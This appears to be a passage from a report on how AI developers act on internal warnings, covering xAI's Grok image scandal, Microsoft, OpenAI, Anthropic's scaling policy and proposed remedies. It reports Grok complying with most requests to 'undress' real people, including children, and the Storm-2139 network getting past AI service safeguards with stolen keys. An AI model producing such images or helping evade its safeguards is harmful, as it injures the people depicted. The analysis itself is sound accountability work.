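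Employees reportedly gave warnings too. Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin interviewed more than half a dozen former employees of X and xAI for *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users* in the Washington Post. Two people told them that X's safety teams had repeatedly warned management that its AI tools could let users make illegal sexual images of children or celebrities. Gold's *Elon Musk’s xAI under fire for failing to rein in ‘digital undressing’* cites a source who said staff had also raised concerns about inappropriate content with Musk himself. The sources are unnamed, but two news organisations reported similar accounts.

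| Date | Warning or event | Known response | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2025 | A worker on the image generator often sees requests to "undress" people | Grok complies about 90% of the time, by the worker's estimate | Siddiqui and colleagues |
| June 2025 | An X post about such requests gets more than 27 million views | None reported | Siddiqui and colleagues |
| 14 August 2025 | Fifteen groups ask US authorities to investigate | None reported from xAI | Consumer Federation of America |
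| 2025, exact dates unknown | X's safety teams warn management repeatedly | xAI adds its editing tools to X in December | Siddiqui and colleagues |
| Weeks before the scandal | Musk is "really unhappy" about limits on the image generator; three senior safety staff announce that they are leaving | None reported | Gold |
| 1 January 2026 | A user complains that the feature works on children | An xAI employee promises tighter safeguards | Gold |
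| 14 January 2026 | Several governments have begun investigating | xAI says it has blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothing on X | Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) |

Before the block of 14 January, xAI had limited image generation on X to paying users. NDTV's *Elon Musk's xAI Sued For Using Child Survivor Photos* reports that an abuse survivor who is suing the company alleges it did this instead of disabling the feature. The Post found that even after the block, people in the United States could still make such images in the separate Grok app. xAI did start hiring more safety staff after the scandal.

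Musk said in January that he was "not aware of any naked underage images generated by Grok". This could be true even if the estimate of 23,000 is right, because that estimate covers sexualised images, many of which may show people in underwear or bikinis. He also said that Grok refuses illegal requests and that "adversarial hacking" of prompts sometimes produces unexpected results. Adversarial prompts don't explain most of what happened, since users could get the images just by asking. News reports quoted a Grok post about "lapses in safeguards", but the chatbot wrote it in reply to users, so it is poor evidence of what the company believed.

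xAI has mostly held users responsible. Musk wrote on 3 January that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in July the company sued a South Carolina man for allegedly making child abuse images with Grok. Users are responsible for asking for such images, but that doesn't explain why xAI released the tool after colleagues at X had reportedly warned about it. Neither xAI nor Musk answered the Post's detailed questions.

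Fragmented knowledge partly explains what happened. X's safety teams struggled to find out which xAI team to contact, and they had little or no oversight of what Grok posted. X's usual filter recognised only known abuse images, not newly edited photos. But if staff did speak directly to Musk, who controlled both companies, at least some of the warnings reached the top.

Incentives explain more of xAI's failure to act on warnings. According to two of the Post's sources, Musk championed a measure called "user active seconds", which tracked how long people talked to Grok. For most of 2025, xAI's AI safety team had only two or three people, while similar teams at rivals had dozens. Grok's average daily downloads rose 72 per cent in the first 19 days of January from the same period in December. Some of that growth probably came from publicity and Grok's new model, but the company was gaining users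 while women and children suffered the harm.

The EU's Digital Services Act also required X, as a very large platform, to assess the risks that its services create, including this kind of danger. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, found that none of X's three annual risk reports assessed Grok. A company that leaves out its riskiest product can truthfully report that its assessment produced no warning. One of X's reports also classed the spread of child abuse material as a "low risk item".

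The legal consequences are still uncertain. The British regulator Ofcom is deciding whether X broke the law, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content*, and the European Commission hasn't finished its investigation. Scripps News' *Lawsuits allege Musk’s Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity* (2026) reports that two state attorneys general sued several of Musk's companies in November 2026. No court has yet ruled on their claims.

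### Where can an employee take a warning?

Harris told ProPublica that Microsoft had nobody like an inspector general, and that an employee who saw something terrible had "no place to go". On 4 June 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published "Right to Warn", an open letter about the same problem. According to TechRepublic, they asked AI companies to stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism, create an anonymous way to report risks, support open criticism and end retaliation. All the current OpenAI employees who signed the letter did so anonymously.

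They had reason to be careful. A few weeks earlier, allegations had become public that people who left OpenAI could lose shares they had already earned if they criticised the company. For some, the shares were worth far more than their salaries. Sam Altman said he was embarrassed and promised to change the agreement.

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) lets employees report concerns anonymously, bans retaliation against anyone who acts in good faith, and says employees may go to an outside authority without telling the company first. The policy treats misconduct and AI safety concerns differently.

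| | Misconduct, such as fraud or harassment | AI safety concern |
|---|---|---|
| Who handles it | An investigation team, after a check for conflicts of interest | The compliance team, with experts on the subject |
| What they try to find out | Whether someone broke a law or policy | Whether the right people are deciding, or have decided, with enough information |
| Formal investigation? | Yes | No |
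| Promised timing | Acknowledgement within 2 business days; normally an update within 30 days | A message when the review ends, with no deadline |
| Where it can go | The responsible manager; serious cases may reach the board's audit committee | Senior leaders, an internal safety group or the board's safety committee |

The procedure for safety concerns would help most when a warning hadn't reached the right people, and much less when they had heard it and rejected it. The managers who refused Harris's request had authority over the product and knew about the flaw, so a compliance officer asking OpenAI's question could have closed his case at once. The same could happen to an investigator at OpenAI whose superiors had declined to refer a user to the police. She would still have one option that Harris says he lacked, because the compliance team can pass her concern to the board's safety committee,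 though she can't insist that it does.

Anonymity also protects employees less when few of them know about a case. If only a dozen have discussed an account, a manager may easily guess who complained.

As well as requiring incident reports, California's SB 53 bars AI developers from punishing employees for reporting a serious danger or a breach of that law. This protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or a superior. Large developers must also give them an anonymous internal channel and monthly updates on any report they make.

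These protections are narrow because the danger must meet the law's high threshold for a catastrophic risk. A warning about sexualised images or one violent user would normally not qualify. California's older whistleblower law protects employees who report what they reasonably believe is a crime, so it may cover a warning about child abuse images. It would give less protection to someone who objects to a dangerous but legal decision, such as leaving a known flaw in a product or not calling the police.

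Going to the press is riskier than going to a regulator. According to OpenAI's policy, EU law protects public disclosure only in limited circumstances, such as when an employee has already reported a concern and nobody took appropriate action in time, or when the public is in imminent danger. Much of what is known about xAI's warnings comes from people who spoke to journalists anonymously because they feared retribution.

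### Did the leaders simply disagree?

Leaders who reject a warning may have weighed it honestly and concluded that the danger was too small to justify the cost. An incentive failure can produce exactly the same decision. The loss a company expects from ignoring a warning is:

chance of the harm × size of the harm × share of the harm that the company bears

Suppose that a protective measure would cost $10 million and that the harm, if it happened, would cost everyone affected $1 billion. (These figures are invented.)

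| Decision-maker | Chance of the harm | Share the company bears | Loss the company expects | Worth $10 million to the company? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believes the warning and would pay for all the harm | 5% | 100% | $50 million | Yes |
| Believes the warning but would pay for a tenth of the harm | 5% | 10% | $5 million | No |
| Doubts the warning and would pay for all the harm | 0.5% | 100% | $5 million | No |

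Suppose a measure costs $10 million and would prevent $50 million of expected harm. A company that bears a tenth of that harm would save itself only $5 million, so it has a financial incentive not to act. Another company may not act because it disagrees about the facts and doubts the harm estimate. Outsiders can't tell the two cases apart, because they see only that neither company acted.

Microsoft can reasonably argue that it disagreed in good faith. In 2017, the security firm CyberArk described the same login weakness to a private group of about ten researchers from various companies. Most were dismissive, and one person at CyberArk recalls them asking what the big deal was. At least one member of the group worked for Microsoft, but those from other companies had no obvious reason to protect Microsoft's sales. The response center was also right that an attacker would need to break into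 a customer's server before exploiting the weakness.

Harris's account counts against honest disagreement as the explanation, because he says the product managers accepted that the flaw was serious and gave commercial reasons for waiting. The New York City police, whom he advised personally, agreed to turn off single sign-on, so at least one very large customer thought the inconvenience was worth it. Microsoft later recommended the same step, but this is weaker evidence because any company might reconsider after a major attack. The response center may have honestly disagreed while the product managers followed their incentives.

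xAI could also argue that its leaders made a considered choice. Musk has long said that other companies censor their models too much, and adults may lawfully make nude pictures of imaginary adults. Safeguards have costs too. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told CNN that scanning images for children slows down responses, takes more computing and sometimes blocks harmless requests.

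But this argument can't justify letting users undress real people and children, because xAI's own rules prohibited pornographic images of real people and the sexualisation of children. At most, its leaders could reasonably have thought that such images would be rare. That was hard to believe if, as one worker estimated, Grok had been granting about 90 per cent of requests to undress people since the spring. A letter from 35 state attorneys general called some of Grok's behaviour "a feature, not a bug", according to Kelley Drye's *35 State AGs Don’t Grok xAI, Issue Letter of Concern*. xAI certainly introduced its spicy mode deliberately, but nobody has shown that it meant its tools to sexualise children.

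Internal documents could separate the two explanations.

| Document | Sign of reasonable disagreement | Sign of an incentive failure |
|---|---|---|
| Notes of the decision | An estimate of the danger and reasons to doubt the warning | Agreement that the danger is serious, followed by reasons about sales or growth |
| Pay and promotion rules for the people who decided | Rewards for preventing harm as well as for growth | Rewards only for launches, revenue or usage |
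| Later reviews | A fresh estimate when new evidence arrives | The same answer with no new analysis |
| Files on threats to the company itself | The same standard of proof | Fast, expensive action on weaker evidence |

Notes alone might mislead an investigator, because incentives can also change what people believe. A manager whose bonus depends on a launch may sincerely come to think the risk is small. The investigator could check for this by comparing the manager's estimate with those of colleagues who had the same evidence but no stake in the launch.

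At Microsoft, the most useful records would be what the response center and the product managers wrote after CyberArk published the weakness in 2017, and after the security firm Mandiant showed in 2019 how to exploit it. At xAI, they would be the messages from X's safety teams and any review the company carried out before it added image editing to X. The states and individuals suing Musk's companies can ask a court to make the companies hand over such records. If the companies settle first, the public may never see them.

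## What makes action on a warning more likely?

Most of the proposed remedies come from hospitals, aviation and armies, and no AI developer has published a test of them. They also address different failures. For example, a deadline helps when a warning goes unanswered, but not when a manager reads it promptly and refuses to act because of a sales target.

### Triggers that name a measure and a deadline

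A company can decide how it will respond to a warning before one arrives, when nobody knows which customer or product would suffer. The developer in the invented travel agency case might adopt this rule: "If an investigator links ten or more accounts to one fraud, we suspend them all within four hours unless the head of enforcement refuses in writing." The head of enforcement can still refuse, but if he doesn't answer, the company suspends the accounts. The revised referral rule that OpenAI described in its letter to Canada changed the evidence required but set no such time limit.

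*Introduction of the medical emergency team (MET) system* (2005), by Ken Hillman and colleagues, reports an experiment with triggers for action in 23 Australian hospitals. Some of the hospitals, chosen at random, set up an emergency team, which staff were to call when a patient's pulse, breathing or other signs crossed a set limit. The rest carried on as usual. Staff in the hospitals with teams made 8.7 emergency calls per 1,000 admissions, compared with 3.1 in the others. But the hospitals with teams did not have measurably fewer cardiac arrests, unexpected deaths or unplanned transfers to intensive care.

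One likely reason is that staff often didn't use the trigger. They called the team for only 30 per cent of the patients who met the criteria and later went into intensive care. A developer could avoid part of this problem by having software start the timer and notify the decision-maker, so that the rule doesn't depend on a busy reviewer remembering it.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

The best-known trigger in the AI industry was in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. From 2023, Anthropic said it would pause training or hold back a model if its models reached a set level of dangerous ability before matching safeguards were ready. The trigger was based on a model's abilities rather than a report about an attacker, but it had the same purpose of deciding on an expensive response in advance.

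Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite of the policy and was giving his own views, believes that without the policy, Anthropic would not have made its models so resistant to jailbreaks in biology and chemistry. The work needed help from many departments with other priorities, and a public goal with a named officer responsible for it got them to cooperate. He is less sure about the policy's effect on security, and worries that a focus on a few measures to protect model weights drew effort away from ordinary security improvements.

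Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the general promise to pause. Anthropic argued that if it paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, one executive told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic also found its thresholds far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but a long laboratory trial didn't settle whether the risk was high.

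Karnofsky gives another reason, which applies to any trigger whose required response would hurt the developer. If Anthropic had declared that a model crossed one of the highest thresholds, its policy would have required a pause that could have badly damaged the company. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that its models were below those thresholds, though he doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic said its assessments were becoming more subjective than it liked even for a lower threshold, which required a written safety case rather than a pause.

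Anthropic still promises to delay a model if it has clear evidence that it is well ahead of everyone else with an extremely capable model, or if it has strong evidence that all its competitors with such models have contained the catastrophic risk and it has not. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to know whether either condition is met. The promise is therefore weak, because it depends on information that competitors keep secret.

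Critics' strongest objection is that people had relied on the old promise. Mowshowitz quotes an Anthropic researcher, Evan Hubinger, who had told a sceptic that the conditions for a pause were "very clear". Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. However, the 2024 version already allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor passed a threshold without equivalent protections. Habryka thinks Anthropic was right to abandon an unworkable policy, and Mowshowitz welcomes its honesty, but both want people to hold the company to account for making the promise.

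GovAI's researchers disliked the change at first but later took a more favourable view, partly because they had never thought Anthropic would actually pause. They still worry that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, and that Anthropic judges its own progress. In 2024, for example, Anthropic reported that it had finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline. It then extended the interval to six months, which it could do because it sets its own deadlines. It argued that rushed tests were worse, which may well be true.

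Anthropic now publishes dated safety goals in place of the promise to pause. Karnofsky argues that people work harder towards ambitious but achievable targets. The results so far are mixed. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company finished an automated system for finding jailbreaks almost three months early. But it had postponed its plan for isolated networks.

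In November 2026, Anthropic delayed its next model although no rule required it to. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that the company moved the start of training from November to January to improve security and safeguards, and assigned more than 100 additional employees to that work. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that it also paused the general release of new advanced models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no incident had prompted the delay.

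This is good evidence that a developer can make a real sacrifice without a binding trigger. But Anthropic chose the timing and length itself, and Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He proposes a law under which regulators could block a model they considered too dangerous. That would directly address the pressure Karnofsky describes, because the people judging whether a model had crossed the threshold would no longer lose money by saying it had.

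Most warnings about misuse call for measures such as suspending accounts or replacing a stolen key, which are much less disruptive than a pause. Triggers should work better for these measures because people can follow the rule without harming the company.

### Written decisions and a second reader

Eighteen months after OpenAI decided not to report the Tumbler Ridge account, the public still doesn't know who made the decision. A developer can prevent this uncertainty, at least internally, by requiring a named person to accept or reject each serious warning in writing, give a reason, and set a date to revisit the warning. This rule makes warnings harder to ignore, and the written reasons help an inquiry distinguish honest disagreement from commercial pressure.

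A written reason for rejecting a warning can still be wrong. In July 2023, an Israeli intelligence analyst warned that a Hamas exercise closely matched a plan Israel had obtained for a large attack. A colonel praised her analysis but called the scenario imaginary and replied, "In short, let's wait patiently", as Ronen Bergman and Adam Goldman reported in the New York Times in November 2023. Hamas attacked that October. The colonel's reason was in writing, but apparently no senior person without a stake in the earlier judgement had to read it.

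A developer could give its rejected warnings to a reviewer who doesn't report to the person who rejected them. In the invented company whose executives ignored 740 of 1,000 warnings, 20 of the ignored warnings were correct. One person spending two hours on each could reread all 740 in 37 weeks. If the reviewer reopened half of the correct warnings and 5 per cent of the wrong ones, the executives would reconsider 46 warnings, 10 of them correct. That seems a reasonable amount of work to halve the number of correct warnings the company ignores.

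Anthropic already has something similar for breaches of its scaling policy. Staff can report them to at least one executive who doesn't answer to the officer in charge of the policy, and the board receives quarterly updates. The company could extend these arrangements to rejected warnings about misuse. Such a review wouldn't depend on an employee being brave enough to complain, as a whistleblower channel does.

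Outside evaluators could do the reviewing if they had access to the files. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to give embedded evaluators access similar to an employee's. Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies haven't fully kept this promise, partly because they want to protect their intellectual property.

Company lawyers may resist written rejections of warnings, because a plaintiff could later use them in court. But staff messages can already become evidence, as they have in the Tumbler Ridge cases. A careful note written at the time can also protect a manager whose sound decision turned out badly, because it shows what she knew when she made it.

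### Assigned dissent

Some organisations appoint a devil's advocate to argue against the prevailing view. This is meant to help at the assessment step, when everyone explains the evidence the same way. After the surprise attack of 1973, Israeli military intelligence set up a small unit for this purpose. Yosef Kuperwasser, a former head of its research division, writes in *Lessons from Israel's Intelligence Reforms* (2007) that the unit employs experienced officers and sends its papers directly to the main decision-makers. Any analyst can also write a "different opinion" memo.

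Israel had a respected, permanent devil's advocate unit in October 2023 and was surprised again, so having such a unit isn't enough to prevent surprise. The unit may still be useful, since nobody knows how many mistakes it prevented in fifty years.

Experiments suggest that assigning someone to dissent helps somewhat, but less than real disagreement. *Group Approaches for Improving Strategic Decision Making* (Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan, 1986) found that groups with a devil's advocate made better recommendations than groups that sought consensus, although members of the consensus groups were happier with the result. *Productive Conflict in Group Decision Making* (Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey, 2002) studied 201 employees and managers in groups of three. Groups whose members really disagreed searched for evidence in a less one-sided way than groups that used a devil's advocate.

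A developer should look for a colleague who really disagrees before assigning someone to play devil's advocate. By most accounts, OpenAI staff already disagreed over Tumbler Ridge, so a devil's advocate would have added little. A devil's advocate might have helped Google more in December 2023, when Linwei Ding gave an innocent explanation for one upload. A colleague assigned to assume he was lying would probably have searched his earlier activity straight away.

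### Exercises and near misses

An exercise can show that a measure won't work before anyone needs it. A developer could simulate a theft of model weights on a Friday evening and see whether the person on duty knows who is authorized to cut off the network, and whether that person answers the phone. This would take a few hours of staff time and might cause some disruption.

Exercises achieve little if nobody has to fix the faults they reveal. In July 2004, American officials rehearsed their response to a fictional hurricane, Pam, that flooded New Orleans. A US Senate committee found in *Hurricane Katrina: A Nation Still Unprepared* (2006) that some of the follow-up work was postponed because money was short. Hurricane Katrina flooded the city thirteen months after the exercise. Each fault an exercise reveals therefore needs a deadline and someone responsible for fixing it.

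Near misses can provide similar lessons from real events. In December 1974, an airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain after a misunderstanding, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had narrowly avoided the same mountain after a similar misunderstanding. That airline had warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach the crew that crashed.

The United States set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976, partly because of this crash. Pilots and other aviation workers send confidential reports to NASA, which removes their names and publishes the lessons. The aviation regulator generally doesn't penalise pilots for unintentional violations they report within ten days. Flying has become much safer since then, but many other things also changed, so nobody can say how much the reports contributed.

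People may become less careful after a narrow escape. *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008) found that people who knew of near misses made riskier choices than those who didn't, apparently because they took good luck as a sign of safety. An AI developer might similarly relax after it reads an alert three months late and finds that nobody got hurt.

Developers could send reports of late reviews, banned users who returned and failed bans to a neutral body that removes the company's name. This would fill some of the gap left by reporting laws, which mostly apply after serious harm. It would also produce a less biased record than lawsuits do, since it would include failures that caused no harm. But because there are only a few large developers, readers could often guess which one had sent a report, and a promise not to punish honest mistakes might also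 protect negligent developers.

### Microsoft's case against Storm-2139

Storm-2139 is Microsoft's name for a network that allegedly used stolen keys to sell access to AI services. According to SecurityWeek, its members found exposed credentials belonging to the services' customers in public sources, altered what the services could do, and gave buyers instructions for making forbidden images. Some members built the tools and others supplied them to buyers, who often used them to make sexual images of celebrities.

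Microsoft discovered the misuse in July 2024. It cut off the network's access, strengthened its safeguards and filed a lawsuit in a Virginia federal court in December. CyberScoop reports that Microsoft sued ten unnamed people and asked the court to let it seize their infrastructure. Microsoft announced the case on 10 January 2025, according to TechTarget's *Microsoft targets AI deepfake cybercrime network in lawsuit*.

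Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (27 February 2025) named four alleged developers, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. In its amended complaint, Microsoft linked the person it had called "Doe 1" to a website, code repositories and stolen keys. It also identified two people in Illinois and Florida but withheld their names because of pending criminal investigations, according to The Record's *Microsoft names developers behind illicit AI used in deepfake scheme*. Microsoft says that after it seized a website, suspected members of the network began blaming one another in emails to its lawyers.

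Several conditions made it easy for Microsoft to act. It had specific targets, including a website that a court could order it to seize. It also had a clear legal claim, since using stolen keys to get into a computer service is a familiar offence. Blocking the network did little harm to honest customers, because they were the owners of the stolen keys. Microsoft's Digital Crimes Unit had also been using the courts to seize criminals' infrastructure for years, so it already had a procedure to follow.

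Other warnings in the public record lacked at least one of these conditions. In the Tumbler Ridge case, OpenAI could link the account to a specific person, but there was no stolen property and no certain crime. The labs copying Claude hid among paying customers, and Anthropic's clearest complaint against many of them was that they had broken a contract.

Even with its advantages, Microsoft took about seven months from discovering the misuse to naming the people it accused. It could take that long because it had already cut off their access. Other developers can also take a quick, reversible step first and then prepare a slower, lasting one. It is less certain that Microsoft's own action had a lasting effect. The allegations come from Microsoft, an American civil judgment is hard to enforce in Iran, and other criminals were using stolen keys to access Claude in 2026.

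### What a developer could measure

A developer can find its delays by recording when each step happens. Suppose the classifier flags the travel agency at 10 a.m. on Tuesday and a reviewer reads the alert 24 hours later. The investigator sends her warning at 10 a.m. on Friday, the head of enforcement decides 72 hours later, on Monday, and the bans take effect 6 hours after that. A faster banning tool would save at most 6 hours, while giving someone the authority to decide at the weekend could save almost three days.

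An auditor would also want to know how often executives reject warnings and how often banned people return. The table gives invented figures for a developer that rewards staff for improving five such measures.

| Measure | Spring | Autumn | How staff could get the autumn figure without protecting anyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median time from alert to review | 30 hours | 4 hours | Open alerts and close them after a glance |
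| Median time from warning to decision | 6 days | 1 day | Record "keep watching" as a decision |
| Median time from decision to measure | 2 days | 3 hours | Choose quick bans instead of slower, lasting fixes |
| Share of warnings rejected | 40% | 10% | Discourage investigators from sending doubtful cases |
| Share of banned actors found again within 30 days | 25% | 5% | Search less hard for them |

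Suppose investigators sent executives 100 warnings in spring and 40 in autumn, and the executives accepted 60 in spring and 36 in autumn. The company acted on fewer warnings in autumn, even though its rejection rate fell from 40 to 10 per cent. If a quarter of banned actors still return but investigators now find only one in five of those who do, the recorded return rate also falls, to 5 per cent.

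None of these measures covers the time between review and warning, so staff could also hide delays there. An investigator might wait to send a warning until her boss has privately agreed to act, which would make the decision seem instant. Medians can miss the worst cases. If nine alerts wait an hour and one waits 90 days, the median is one hour. Alerts that nobody has opened don't have a review time, so a company with a large backlog could still report short review times.

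Companies can game measures of how well they handle warnings. An auditor can catch much of this by rereading a random sample of closed alerts, counting the unopened ones and searching independently for banned users who have returned. The auditor can also plant realistic test cases and time the response. This would require real access to the company's files, and zero data retention would still leave gaps. Mowshowitz has a similar worry about mandatory risk reports, since he doesn't know how a law could specify one that a reluctant company would find hard to game. Companies should therefore use these measures to find problems and avoid basing bonuses on the results.

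### The case against more escalation

All these remedies make it easier to raise a warning or harder to reject one, so they could lead to many more false alarms. A manager who has to sign each rejection may approve doubtful measures to protect herself. If the executives at the invented company accepted half of the 740 warnings they used to ignore, they would act on 10 more correct warnings and 360 more wrong ones. That is 36 wrong warnings for each correct one, whereas the independent reviewer reopened fewer than four.

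The objection is very strong against automatic police referrals but much weaker against suspensions, which the company can quickly reverse. When a deadline for a referral passes, the case should therefore go to a more senior person rather than straight to the police.

More escalation could also mean more surveillance. A developer has to store identifying details about banned users to recognize them if they return, and it has to store conversations to reread old alerts. Some of this is hard to avoid, but the developer can limit how long it keeps the data and who can see it. It can also record when a manager received a warning and what she decided without collecting more information about users.

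Writing up decisions also takes time away from other work. An hour spent on each of 1,000 decisions adds up to half a year of a manager's working time, and investigators may write for the auditor when they should be looking for attackers. Karnofsky had a similar concern at Anthropic, where he feared that heavy requirements would divert safety staff from more important work and lead people to follow the letter of a rule rather than its purpose. A developer can reduce the burden by requiring a full written decision only when the possible harm is severe or the measure is hard to reverse. A reviewer could then ban an ordinary spam account without writing one.
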